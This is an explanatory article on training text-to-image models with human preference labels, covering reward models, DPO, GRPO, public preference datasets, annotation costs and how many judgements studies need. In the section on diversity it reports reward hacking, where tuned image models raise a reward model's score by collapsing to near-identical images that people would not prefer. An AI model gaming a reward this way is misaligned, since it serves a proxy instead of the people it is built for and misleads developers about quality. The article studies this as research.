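# Scaling human feedback for image generation models while preserving output diversity

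## Background: how human choices are used to train an image model

A text-to-image model produces pictures from a written prompt. As McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, developers train one in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large, loosely filtered collection of captioned images to teach the model to produce a wide range of pictures. Post-training, which is much shorter, concentrates the model's output on the pictures people want, such as ones with better composition or more expressive light. Nobody can write "better composition" as a formula, so developers ask people to choose between images and train the model on their choices. Preference optimisation is any further training that makes preferred images more likely. It generally makes individual pictures more appealing, but the choices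 are slow and costly to collect, and a model trained too heavily on them can end up giving all its pictures the same polished look.

### From noise to a picture

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. In both families, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show, a neural network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to images. The flow version is the easier one to write down. Training takes an image x from the collection, draws an array of random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

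x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. Many models use a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, and the same formulas apply, as *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) notes.

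To make a new image, the sampler starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and works backwards in small steps, each against the predicted velocity. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which many experiments in this field use, takes 40 steps by default. At each step, the network's best prediction is an average over all the images that fit the current noisy one, because the starting noise contains no particular image. At the first step, almost any image that suits the prompt still fits, so the average is a blur. Each later step narrows the range of possible images, settling coarse layout before fine detail.

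One prompt can yield many images because generation starts from random noise. The prompt "a fox in the snow" does not specify the fox's pose, the time of day, or whether the picture is a photograph or a watercolour, and the starting noise influences these details. With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt and noise always give the same picture, while a new seed (the number that sets the noise) gives a new one. A trained model therefore defines a probability distribution over images x for each prompt c, written π(x | c), which preference optimisation reshapes.

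### One preference pair and the score behind it

Suppose the model makes two images, A and B, for the prompt "a fox in the snow", and a rater picks A. The prompt, the two images and a label recording which one the rater preferred make up a preference pair. One person's answer about one pair is a judgement, and a pair's label may combine several judgements. The label does not show why A won, by how much, or whether either image is good. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) stress this last limitation in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*. In a widely used public dataset, they found winning images with visible artefacts and unnatural colour that had been preferred only because the alternatives were worse.

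To turn choices into numbers, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each image has a score r for its prompt, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability of each outcome:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.69. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

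A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns such a score. Developers fit it by minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

In the example, the rater picked A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the rater picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as hard. Labels can also be fractional. If seven of ten raters choose A (70% annotator agreement), the training target is 0.7. The predicted 0.69 is so close to this target that the pair barely changes the scores.

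*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early general-purpose reward model built this way. Annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs and trained the model on them to produce a score. On unseen comparisons, the model picked the human favourite 65% of the time, compared with 55% for CLIP, a general model of how well an image matches a text. The realistic ceiling is well below 100%, since the project's researchers agreed with one another only about 71% of the time. A reward model is thus a rough substitute for a human rater, but it can score millions of images that no person has looked at.

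### Training the generator on the pairs directly

Most methods aim at some version of one objective, which balances the score against the distance from where the model began:

maximise E{r(c, x)} − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the model in training, and E{ } is an average over prompts and the images the model makes for them. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the generator from before preference optimisation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and the second term as a whole is called the KL penalty. The smaller β is, the further the tuned model can move from the reference model to raise its score.

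Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on this objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, which can be inverted to give an implied score for an image under any tuned model. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the image's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a training rule that needs only the pairs, so the fox pair can be used directly.

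For diffusion models there is a snag. The probability of a finished image depends on every denoising path that could have led to it, and computing that is far too expensive. Lai and colleagues set out the way around it. The derivation first replaces the finished image with a whole path from noise to image. The logarithm of a path's probability splits into a sum over its T steps, so a single randomly chosen step, multiplied by T, can stand for the sum. Each step is a Gaussian, whose log-probability comes down to a squared prediction error. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the original one. For one pair, Chen and colleagues use it in this form:

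loss = −log sigmoid( −βT · ( (e_θ(w) − e_ref(w)) − (e_θ(l) − e_ref(l)) ) )

The term e_θ(w) is the tuned model's squared error in predicting a known amount of noise added to the winning image. The term e_ref(w) is the frozen reference model's error on the same noisy image, and the two terms with l are the same quantities for the losing image. The first inner bracket measures how much worse the tuned model has become at denoising the winner, and the second measures the same for the loser. The loss falls when the first number drops below the second. The factor β again sets how closely the tuned model must match the reference model, and training averages the loss over pairs, noise levels and draws of noise.

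In an example with invented numbers, the two models start out identical, so both brackets are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the error on image A from 0.20 to 0.18 and raises the error on image B from 0.20 to 0.23, the difference between the brackets is −0.05 and, with βT = 20, the loss falls to 0.31. If the error on A instead rises to 0.21 and the error on B rises to 0.26, the difference and the loss are the same as before, although the model has become worse at producing the image that the rater liked. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) identifies this as a limitation of standard DPO, because the loss falls as the margin between winner and loser widens, which does not guarantee that the winner's own error goes down.

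### Training the generator against a reward model

The other main use of the pairs is to fit a reward model and then optimise the generator against its scores. The fox pair is used only to fit the reward model. During optimisation, the generator makes new images and the reward model scores them in place of the rater.

When the reward model is differentiable, training can calculate how the score would change with each pixel and trace this gradient back through the sampler to the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues used this approach in a method called ReFL. They found that ImageReward's scores separated good images from bad ones only after about 30 of 40 denoising steps, so they sent the gradient into one randomly chosen late step. Training was very unstable when they used only the last step. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues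 (2023) sent the gradient through the full chain of steps and through shortened versions of it. By contrast, they found that using only the last step gave the best reward for the computing power used. On an automatic aesthetic score, their method was more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning, which uses the score but not its gradient.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from language models, also needs nothing but scores, so it works with rewards that have no gradient, such as a program that counts objects. For one prompt the generator makes a group of G images. The reward model scores each of them, and training standardises the scores within the group:

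A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

A_i is the advantage of image i. Four images with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then makes the denoising steps that led to the fourth image more probable and those that led to the first two less probable. It also limits how much a single update can change any step's probability, and usually subtracts a KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages of four images with almost equal scores as large as those of four images with very different scores, even if the small differences are only noise in the reward model.

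A flow model's sampler is deterministic, so GRPO has no step probabilities to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding fresh noise at every step, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. It also cut the steps per training image from 40 to 10, which made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward. Generating images still takes up the largest share of training. In the *SPROUT* runs (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026), generating and scoring the images took about 56% of each training iteration.

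These methods arrived within about two years. In February 2023, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, had people mark about 27,000 images as good or bad matches for their prompts. They trained a reward function on the marks, then continued training Stable Diffusion on its own images, giving more weight to those that scored well. ImageReward followed in April, and Clark and colleagues published their work in September. Bram Wallace and colleagues then adapted DPO to diffusion models. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO* (2025) both applied group-based training to image generation, and each claims to be the first to do so. *Flow-GRPO* raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, an automatic test of object counts, colours and positions. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), describes "explosive growth"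 in such work since mid-2025.

### Two kinds of variety, and the problem

Within-prompt diversity is how much the images differ when one prompt is sampled repeatedly. Given the prompt "a portrait of a violinist" four times, a diverse model might return an old man in a kitchen, then a girl on a stage seen from behind, while a narrow one returns the same young woman in the same golden light each time. Across-prompt range is how well a model produces the different styles, faces, layouts and tones that different prompts request. For example, a charcoal sketch should look like charcoal, and a harsh flash photograph should look harsh. A model can have either property without the other. It may follow every request for a style but produce only one composition for each, or it may vary pose and setting but give every image the same glossy finish.

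Users have reasons to want both. A short prompt leaves most of the picture open, and four candidates give the user little choice if they are nearly identical. In the user study in *It's Never Too Late* (2026), people preferred sets of images that the method had made more varied by adjusting their starting noise. Tastes also differ. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) shows pairs in which two users preferred different images, so a model that produces only one of the two will disappoint someone. Range matters most to designers working to a brief, who can't use a sunlit render when the job calls for a flat, grey poster. Variety also helps model developers, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of images. Hu and colleagues point out that a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing except through the penalty.

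Preference optimisation can damage both. In 2023, Clark and colleagues found that their models at first produced better images, then collapsed to very similar high-scoring ones. They classed this as reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score in ways that people would not prefer. When Liu and colleagues trained on a reward model of human preference without the KL penalty, different seeds came to give nearly identical pictures in a single style. Their automatic measures of image quality did not fall, but each of those measures looks at one image at a time, so it does not register similarity between images. DPO has the same tendency. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), samples from one prompt stayed less varied under standard DPO than under the paper's own method, and the gap widened as training went on.

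Optimising for a preference score can also reduce diversity, a problem usually called preference mode collapse, the term used in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025). When the paper's raters compared models for variety of tone, they chose the untuned FLUX model 26.7% of the time and the version tuned with Flow-GRPO only 7.7%. The paper was also promoting its own remedy, which came first with 33.7%, but the drop from the untuned model to the Flow-GRPO version is large.

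Collecting more human judgements takes money and raters' time, but it should improve a flawed score's estimate of which of two images people would choose. These judgements don't record how much the model's images for a prompt differ, because a rater who picks one picture of a fox over another never sees the other foxes the model would draw for that prompt. Optimising the model harder on the judgements can also narrow its output further.

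## How preference labels are collected and what they cost

Reward models and DPO both need preference pairs, often hundreds of thousands of them. To collect them, a research team chooses prompts, generates images, recruits raters and decides how to combine their answers. How the team does each of these affects what a model can learn from the pairs. Six public datasets cover most of the range of approaches: ImageReward's dataset, Pick-a-Pic, three versions of the Human Preference Dataset (HPDv1, HPDv2 and HPDv3), and the Multi-dimensional Human Preference dataset (MHP).

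### Choosing prompts and generating candidates

Prompts usually come from people who already use image models. Xu and colleagues took the prompts for ImageReward from DiffusionDB, a public archive of 1.8 million prompts and the images made from them. To get a varied selection, they turned each prompt into a vector and linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours. They then picked 10,000 prompts one at a time, using a score based on how many of a prompt's neighbours were still unpicked.

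Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that about 15% of the user-written prompts in DiffusionDB named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% named the art site ArtStation. Some prompts contradicted themselves, such as by asking for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyper-realism. For HPDv2, the team had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. A prompt for the goddess Isis that named two artists and a Renaissance oil style became a request for a regal depiction of Isis. Raters can judge images for the shorter prompt more easily, but their choices don't show how well a model follows a request for a style.

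Prompts also cover subjects unevenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, sorted about 52,000 usable prompts for MHP into seven categories and found some categories nearly empty. They used GPT-4 to write more prompts for those categories, which brought the total to 66,389.

For the images, Xu and colleagues used those DiffusionDB already had for each prompt, while later teams generated new ones with several models. In MHP, about 80% of pairs compare images from different models, and the other 20% compare images from the same model under different settings.

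The mix of models used to generate image pairs matters because raters agree more often when the models differ widely in quality. In HPDv2's test set, raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. During GRPO, a reward model has to rank several images from a single generator, which is closer to the second comparison. Pairs from very unequal models get more consistent labels but are less similar to the reward model's task.

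### Recruiting and screening raters

Teams that hire annotators test them first, usually by checking how often their answers match other people's. Xu and colleagues compared candidates' answers with those of the researchers and the other annotators, and rejected candidates with low agreement. Zhang and colleagues recruited 210 people for MHP and dropped 12 whose trial answers differed too much from the majority's. For HPDv3, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used a test set of 600 pairs labeled by 20 professional artists. Candidates had to match the artists' answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set.

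If the answers are independent, someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right, so the test is very good at stopping careless raters. But it also excludes many careful people whose taste differs somewhat from the artists'. An attentive person who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs passes only 24% of the time. At 80%, the rate at which the artists agreed with each other, the pass rate is 63%.

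HPDv2's procedure left more room for such people. Candidates ranked the images in 300 groups, and a checker compared their top choices with the checker's own. Candidates with low scores could still be hired if they explained their choices well, and 61% of all candidates were hired. The final team had 50 annotators and 7 checkers, none with special training in art. The dataset's documentation acknowledges that it is usually hard to tell whether two people's choices differ because of noise or taste.

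Research teams keep checking annotators' work after hiring them. Xu and colleagues had inspectors review every annotation, the HPDv2 team cross-checked at least 10% of tasks, and Zhang and colleagues sent 20% of MHP to inspectors and relabelled the data where the inspectors' answers differed significantly. Even so, a very large dataset can come from a small group of people, as with HPDv2, whose 798,090 choices were made by 57 annotators. HPDv3 had more annotators, but 89% of them were between 18 and 40.

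### Asking the question and combining the answers

The simplest way to collect a preference label is to ask a rater which of two images they prefer. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tried three formats in *Pick-a-Pic*: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with a tie option. Two images with a tie option gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. In training, a tie gives each image a target of 0.5.

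Paid annotators can do longer tasks. ImageReward's annotators first categorised each prompt and flagged problems in it. They then rated every image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match with the prompt and fidelity (whether objects look as they should), and ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies. Finally, they dragged the images into five slots from best to worst, at most two to a slot. The software rejected rankings that contradicted the ratings.

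Raters get written rules for judging a good-looking image that departs from the prompt. Xu and colleagues told annotators that realism and harmlessness usually outweigh a closer match with the text. Under HPDv2's stronger rule, the image with greater appeal and fidelity wins even if the other fits the prompt better, and raters turn to the prompt mainly when two images look about equally good. In one of its examples, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture of a cat with elf ears beats a badly distorted picture. HPDv3's guideline lists detail, artistry and aesthetics, and raters are told not to consider only the match with the text.

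Such rules are sensible for weeding out broken images but less suited to prompts for plain ones. A rater who follows HPDv2's rule may have to choose an attractive, sunlit render when the prompt is for a flat, grey poster, and a model trained on many such labels may learn to ignore the prompt. None of the three sets of instructions covers whether the images for a prompt differ from one another.

A ranking of k images yields up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs in a dataset can overstate the number of independent opinions in it. One annotator's odd ranking of four images affects up to 6 labels, and an odd ranking of nine affects up to 36. HPDv2's training set has 645,090 comparisons, which come from 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one annotator. Its test set has 400 groups, each ranked by ten people. In MHP, three annotators score both images of every pair, and the team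 averages their results.

### Hired annotators, volunteers and customers

Hiring raters gives a team the most control, because the team can choose the prompts, balance the pairs, write the rules and record who the raters are. Xu and colleagues took two months to annotate 8,878 valid prompts this way, producing 136,892 pairs, or about 15 per prompt. Only one annotator handled each prompt, which they list as a limitation. On a separate set of pairs, two annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time.

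Hired annotators judge other people's requests without knowing what those people had in mind. Someone who types "a fox in the snow" may want an image for a children's book or for a wildlife calendar. Kirstain and colleagues avoided this problem by building a free web application where people judged images generated from their own prompts. The application shows two images, and the user picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the loser, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt.

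The Pick-a-Pic team recruited users through social media and got their consent to publish their choices. Users had to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team banned people who answered implausibly fast or ran several sessions at once, and it capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit it occasionally raised. The team collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users and used 583,747 of them for training in the paper's experiments. The dataset includes anonymous user identifiers, so researchers can group choices by person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 users with the most pairs.

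Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict users' choices, to find out how much a prompt's author knows that others don't. These predictors scored 68.0%, while random answers score 56.8% because a tie earns half a point. PickScore, the reward model the team trained on the data, scored 70.5%. The human predictors covered only about a quarter of the distance between chance and perfect prediction, so an annotator's label is a rather weak guide to what the person who wrote the prompt would have picked.

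Volunteers also skew the data, because they write about whatever interests them and some reuse the same prompt many times. The HPDv2 team found that prompts occurring more than 50 times in Pick-a-Pic make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues compensated by giving frequent prompts less weight in training. The winning image also stays on the screen, so one strong image can account for many consecutive labels.

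Choices that users make inside a working product are even cheaper to collect. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the HPDv1 dataset for *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* from the public chat logs of a Discord server where a bot ran Stable Diffusion. A user sent a prompt, the bot returned several images, usually four, and the user sent one back for refinement. These messages followed a fixed pattern, so a program could extract the choices. About seven weeks of logs yielded 25,205 choices by 2,659 users.

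These choices reflect real use because nobody was answering a research question. But a user might refine a flawed image because its layout is promising, so a pick doesn't always show a preference. Picking one image from four also leaves the order of the other three unknown. The team warns that its users were a narrow group of enthusiasts, many of whom wrote prompts tuned to Stable Diffusion's quirks. Other people guessed the user's pick correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% by chance. The data collection had no ethics review, on the grounds that the messages were public, whereas Pick-a-Pic's users had agreed to publication.

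### HPDv3, a mixed collection

Ma and colleagues released HPDv3 in August 2025 with 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons, by their count the largest collection of its kind at the time. It combines paid annotation with product choices, and its images come from three sources.

- The team kept HPDv2's prompts and added images from newer generators, including FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.
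- It selected 57,759 high-quality photographs from about 5 million, had a vision-language model describe them, and gave the descriptions to generators as prompts. Raters could then compare a generated image with a real photograph.
- It gathered 331,955 images from the Discord channels of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, along with the selections that users had made there.

For the first two sources, 9 to 19 annotators who had passed the entry test judged each pair. The team used only pairs above a high confidence threshold to train its reward model, HPSv3. This filter also removes pairs on which people's tastes differ. Each Midjourney label is a single user's choice, with no entry test. These labels supplied 150,000 of the roughly 1.5 million training pairs. Another 250,000 came from HPDv2, where one annotator had ranked each training group, and 470,000 came from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward.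 The remaining 652,000 pairs, less than half of the total, were newly annotated.

| Collection | Who chose | Size | People behind each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 136,892 pairs | 1 |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | Users of a free web application | 583,747 training pairs | 1, who wrote the prompt |
| HPDv1 | Discord users | 25,205 choices, mostly one from four | 1, who wrote the prompt |
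| HPDv2 | Hired annotators | 798,090 comparisons | 1 in training, 10 in testing |
| MHP | Hired annotators | 918,315 pairs | 3 |
| HPDv3 | Hired annotators and Midjourney users | 1.17 million comparisons | 9 to 19 if annotated, 1 if from Midjourney |

Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, and conclude that their labels are more reliable. Nine or more screened raters per pair surely give a steadier label than one, but the size of the improvement is harder to trust. The HPDv2 team reports that two of its raters agreed 78.1% of the time on the test set, so the two papers evidently calculate agreement differently. HPDv3 also includes photographs and images from generators ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to FLUX.1 dev. Raters agree more readily when two images differ greatly in quality, so some of the higher agreement may come from easier pairs.

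### Asking for more than a choice

In MHP, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to score each image from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: aesthetics, detail quality, match with the prompt, and overall impression. In one of their examples, the left image is more beautiful but the right one fits the prompt better, so which image is better depends on the dimension being scored.

The dimensions were partly independent. PickScore, which gives only an overall score, predicted MHP's aesthetic choices 71% of the time but its detail choices only 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' own model, trained on all four kinds of score, reached 85% on detail. It predicted the overall choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a model of the same design trained only on the overall scores. The extra scores were useful for predicting detail or aesthetics separately, but they added little to the prediction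 of which image people liked better.

RichHF-18K records where an image fails. *Rich human feedback for text-to-image generation* (He and Li, 2024) describes how annotators click on the places that look implausible or contradict the prompt. They then mark the words of the prompt that the image got wrong and give four scores on a five-point scale. For "A panda riding a motorcycle", one generated image had two pandas with distorted noses and faulty wheel spokes. The annotators' marks identify the noses and the spokes, whereas a preference label would show at most that this image lost.

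The dataset covers about 18,000 images taken from Pick-a-Pic. He and Li's team trained a model to predict the marks and scores. They fine-tuned Google's Muse generator on images that the model predicted to be highly plausible, which reduced visible faults in side-by-side comparisons. They also had Muse repaint only the regions the model flagged. A plain preference score can't support that kind of repair because it doesn't show where the faults are. The team says the marks for mismatches with the prompt need better annotation.

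More detailed labels don't automatically give a better reward model. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* on about 5,000 images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted finer attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or whether it showed the actions in the prompt, and then combined them in a weighted sum. The direct model predicted ratings of unseen images better. It was also cheaper, assuming each attribute costs as much to label as the overall rating. Under that assumption, labeling twelve attributes as well as the overall rating makes each image thirteen times as expensive.

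The finer labels did help in a second, artificial experiment, in which the researchers knew which attributes determined the target. In the first experiment, AI models produced the attribute labels, and a weighted sum is a crude way to combine them, so the result doesn't rule out that detailed human answers would have helped. It does show that a team should test a longer questionnaire on a small sample before paying for it at scale.

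### What a set of labels costs

The wage bill for a set of labels is the product of three factors:

cost = number of pairs × judgements per pair × price per judgement

The price of a judgement is the hourly wage multiplied by the time the judgement takes. Published wages are rare, but HPDv2's checklist gives 20 yuan an hour for annotators (a little under $3 in 2023) and 25 yuan for checkers, although the same paper notes elsewhere that annotators preferred not to disclose their pay. Ma and colleagues report average completion times of 9.56 and 5.74 seconds for two example pairs. Two pairs are too few to be reliable, so the following figures assume ten seconds per judgement. At 20 yuan an hour, one judgement costs 0.056 yuan.

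| Pairs | Judgements per pair | Price per judgement | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.056 yuan | 5,600 yuan |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.056 yuan | 56,000 yuan |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.056 yuan | 556,000 yuan |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.28 yuan (illustrative) | 278,000 yuan |

The last row applies if the wage is five times as high, or if a longer question takes 50 seconds. A team could label a million pairs once for the price of labelling 100,000 pairs ten times each. The better choice depends on how much raters disagree and how many pairs a reward model needs.

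These wages are only part of the cost. If checkers repeat 10% of the judgements at 25 yuan an hour, the bill rises by 12.5%. Discarding pairs costs more, because a team that keeps only half of its annotated pairs pays twice as much for each one it uses. Teams also pay to generate the images, write the guidelines and test candidates they don't hire.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for HPDv3. The 652,000 newly annotated pairs in HPSv3's training set, at 9 to 19 judgements each, amount to 5.9 to 12.4 million judgements. At ten seconds each, that is 16,000 to 34,000 hours of work, not counting any pairs the team annotated but left out. At HPDv2's wage, the labour would cost 330,000 to 690,000 yuan, although Ma and colleagues don't state what they paid.

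Companies can collect preference labels from a product without paying annotators, because users choose images for their own purposes. This gives companies with popular image generators a large advantage over academic groups. They still have to pay to run the service, and the labels have the distortions already seen in HPDv1.

### Why labels age

A preference label compares two particular images, so it becomes outdated as image models improve. ImageReward's annotators found malformed bodies in about 21% of the Stable Diffusion images they examined. When faults are that common, many choices simply favor the less flawed image. Newer generators make fewer such errors, so their users more often choose between two clean images on grounds such as mood or composition. Older labels contain much less information about those choices.

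Reward models trained on older data do lose accuracy on newer images. Ma and colleagues tested several of them on both HPDv2 and HPDv3:

| Reward model | Accuracy on HPDv2 | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2, trained on HPDv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| MPS, trained on MHP | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The older models' age explains only part of their drop on HPDv3. HPSv3 also does worse on that test, by 8.5 points, which suggests that the newer test is harder. HPSv3 has an advantage there too, because it trained on data collected in the same way. Still, the older models fall by 14 to 19 points, and a reward model that is right only 65% of the time gives a weak signal for training a modern generator.

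In DPO, if both images in a pair came from an old model, the winner may be worse than what the generator being trained already produces. Chen and colleagues found flawed images among the winners, which shows how this can happen.

The HPDv2 team planned to update its dataset when the scores stopped matching people's preferences for new generators. But researchers still use old collections because they are free and large. *FestDPO* (September 2026) used the second version of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs made by Stable Diffusion 2.1, early variants of Stable Diffusion XL and a model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPDv3 is newer, but some of the most recent generators named in its training data, FLUX.1 dev and Infinity, date from 2024. A team that wants labels for its current model has to pay to redo part of the collection with each new generation of models.

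## How many labels are needed

The number of fresh labels a team has to buy for each new generator depends on what the labels are for. Finding out which of two models people prefer takes hundreds or thousands of judgements. Training a reward model to score any image for any prompt takes far more. Learning what a particular group or person likes takes fewer judgements, but they have to come from that group or person, who may be hard to find.

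### Comparing two models

Suppose raters comparing images from a tuned model and the original would choose the tuned model 55% of the time in the long run. A small sample can't reliably show this preference. Even if the two models were equally good, the tuned one would win at least 55 of 100 judgements about 18% of the time.

The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. A test at this standard reports a difference between two equally good models only 5% of the time, and it detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. If p is the true win rate, the number of independent judgements needed is roughly

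n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For p = 0.55, the numerator is 1.95 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives about 780 judgements.

| True win rate | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
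| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) applied the 90% version to several public datasets. In Pick-a-Pic, 14.2% of the image comparisons had a margin of ten points or less, so they need hundreds to thousands of judgements. Lee concludes that many studies reporting no difference between two models collected too few judgements to find one.

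Lee also suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements before paying for the full study. The pilot can rule out a hopeless plan, but its estimate is rough. In one of Lee's examples, 50 judgements give a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of about 731 judgements. But the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the right size could be under 100 or many thousands.

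The formula counts only judgements that pick a winner. If 30% of answers are ties, a team needs about 1,100 answers to get 780 decisive ones. The formula also assumes that judgements are independent, which fails when each rater answers many questions. Suppose each rater gives 20 judgements and any two judgements from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so 780 becomes about 1,520. In the real rating data used in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the budget needed for a significant result.

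Prompts need to vary too, because 780 judgements on one prompt describe only that prompt. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) repeatedly drew random subsets from 1,000 captions and ranked four models on each subset. The rankings were consistent only with more than 100 prompts, even though the models' average realism scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.1 out of 5. Two versions of one modern generator usually score much closer together than that.

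### Groups and individuals

The same formula applies within a group of raters, but only that group's judgements count. If the group makes up 10% of randomly recruited raters, collecting 780 judgements from it takes about 7,800 judgements in total. If it makes up 1%, the total rises to about 78,000. Recruiting the group's members directly reduces the total to 780 but adds the cost of finding them.

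These figures are for detecting that the group itself prefers one model. Showing that a 10% group's win rate differs from everyone else's by five percentage points takes slightly more judgements, about 8,700 in total, because both win rates are uncertain.

At ten seconds each, one person could give 780 judgements in a little over two hours, but few users would. Pick-a-Pic's users made an average of about 150 choices each. Even if all of a user's choices had compared the same two models, they would reliably reveal only a preference of about 61% or stronger. They would also reveal little about which images that person likes for which prompts, so personal reward models also have to learn from other people's labels.

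### Scoring any image for any prompt

A comparison of two models estimates one number, their win rate. A reward model has to estimate the effect of everything that makes people prefer one image over another. The best-known theory of how many comparisons this takes comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. It describes each image for a prompt by d numerical features φ and treats the true score as a weighted sum of them:

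r(c, x) = θ₁φ₁(c, x) + … + θ_dφ_d(c, x)

Training has to find the d weights. With n comparisons, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The error here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score difference between two images, over the pairs in the training data. For a 1% chance of failure the log term is only 4.6, while d may be in the thousands, so the error is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With ten times as many features, reaching the same error takes ten times as many comparisons.

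If C were 1, then 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons would give an error of 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an error of that size moves the predicted win rate of two closely matched images by about 2.5 points. But nobody knows C for a real reward model, so the theory shows how the number of labels needed grows without giving the number itself.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one true score per image and prompt.
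- The true score is a weighted sum of features that are known and fixed in advance.
- Features and weights stay within known limits, and C grows quickly as those limits widen.
- The judgements are independent, given the images.

Real reward models break the second assumption, because training usually changes the features as well as the weights. What the network learned beforehand still matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues trained three networks on the same HPSv3 data, and their accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs differed by up to 13.4 points. The network built on CLIP reached 63.5%, while those built on the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of a vision-language model reached 66.3% and 76.9%.

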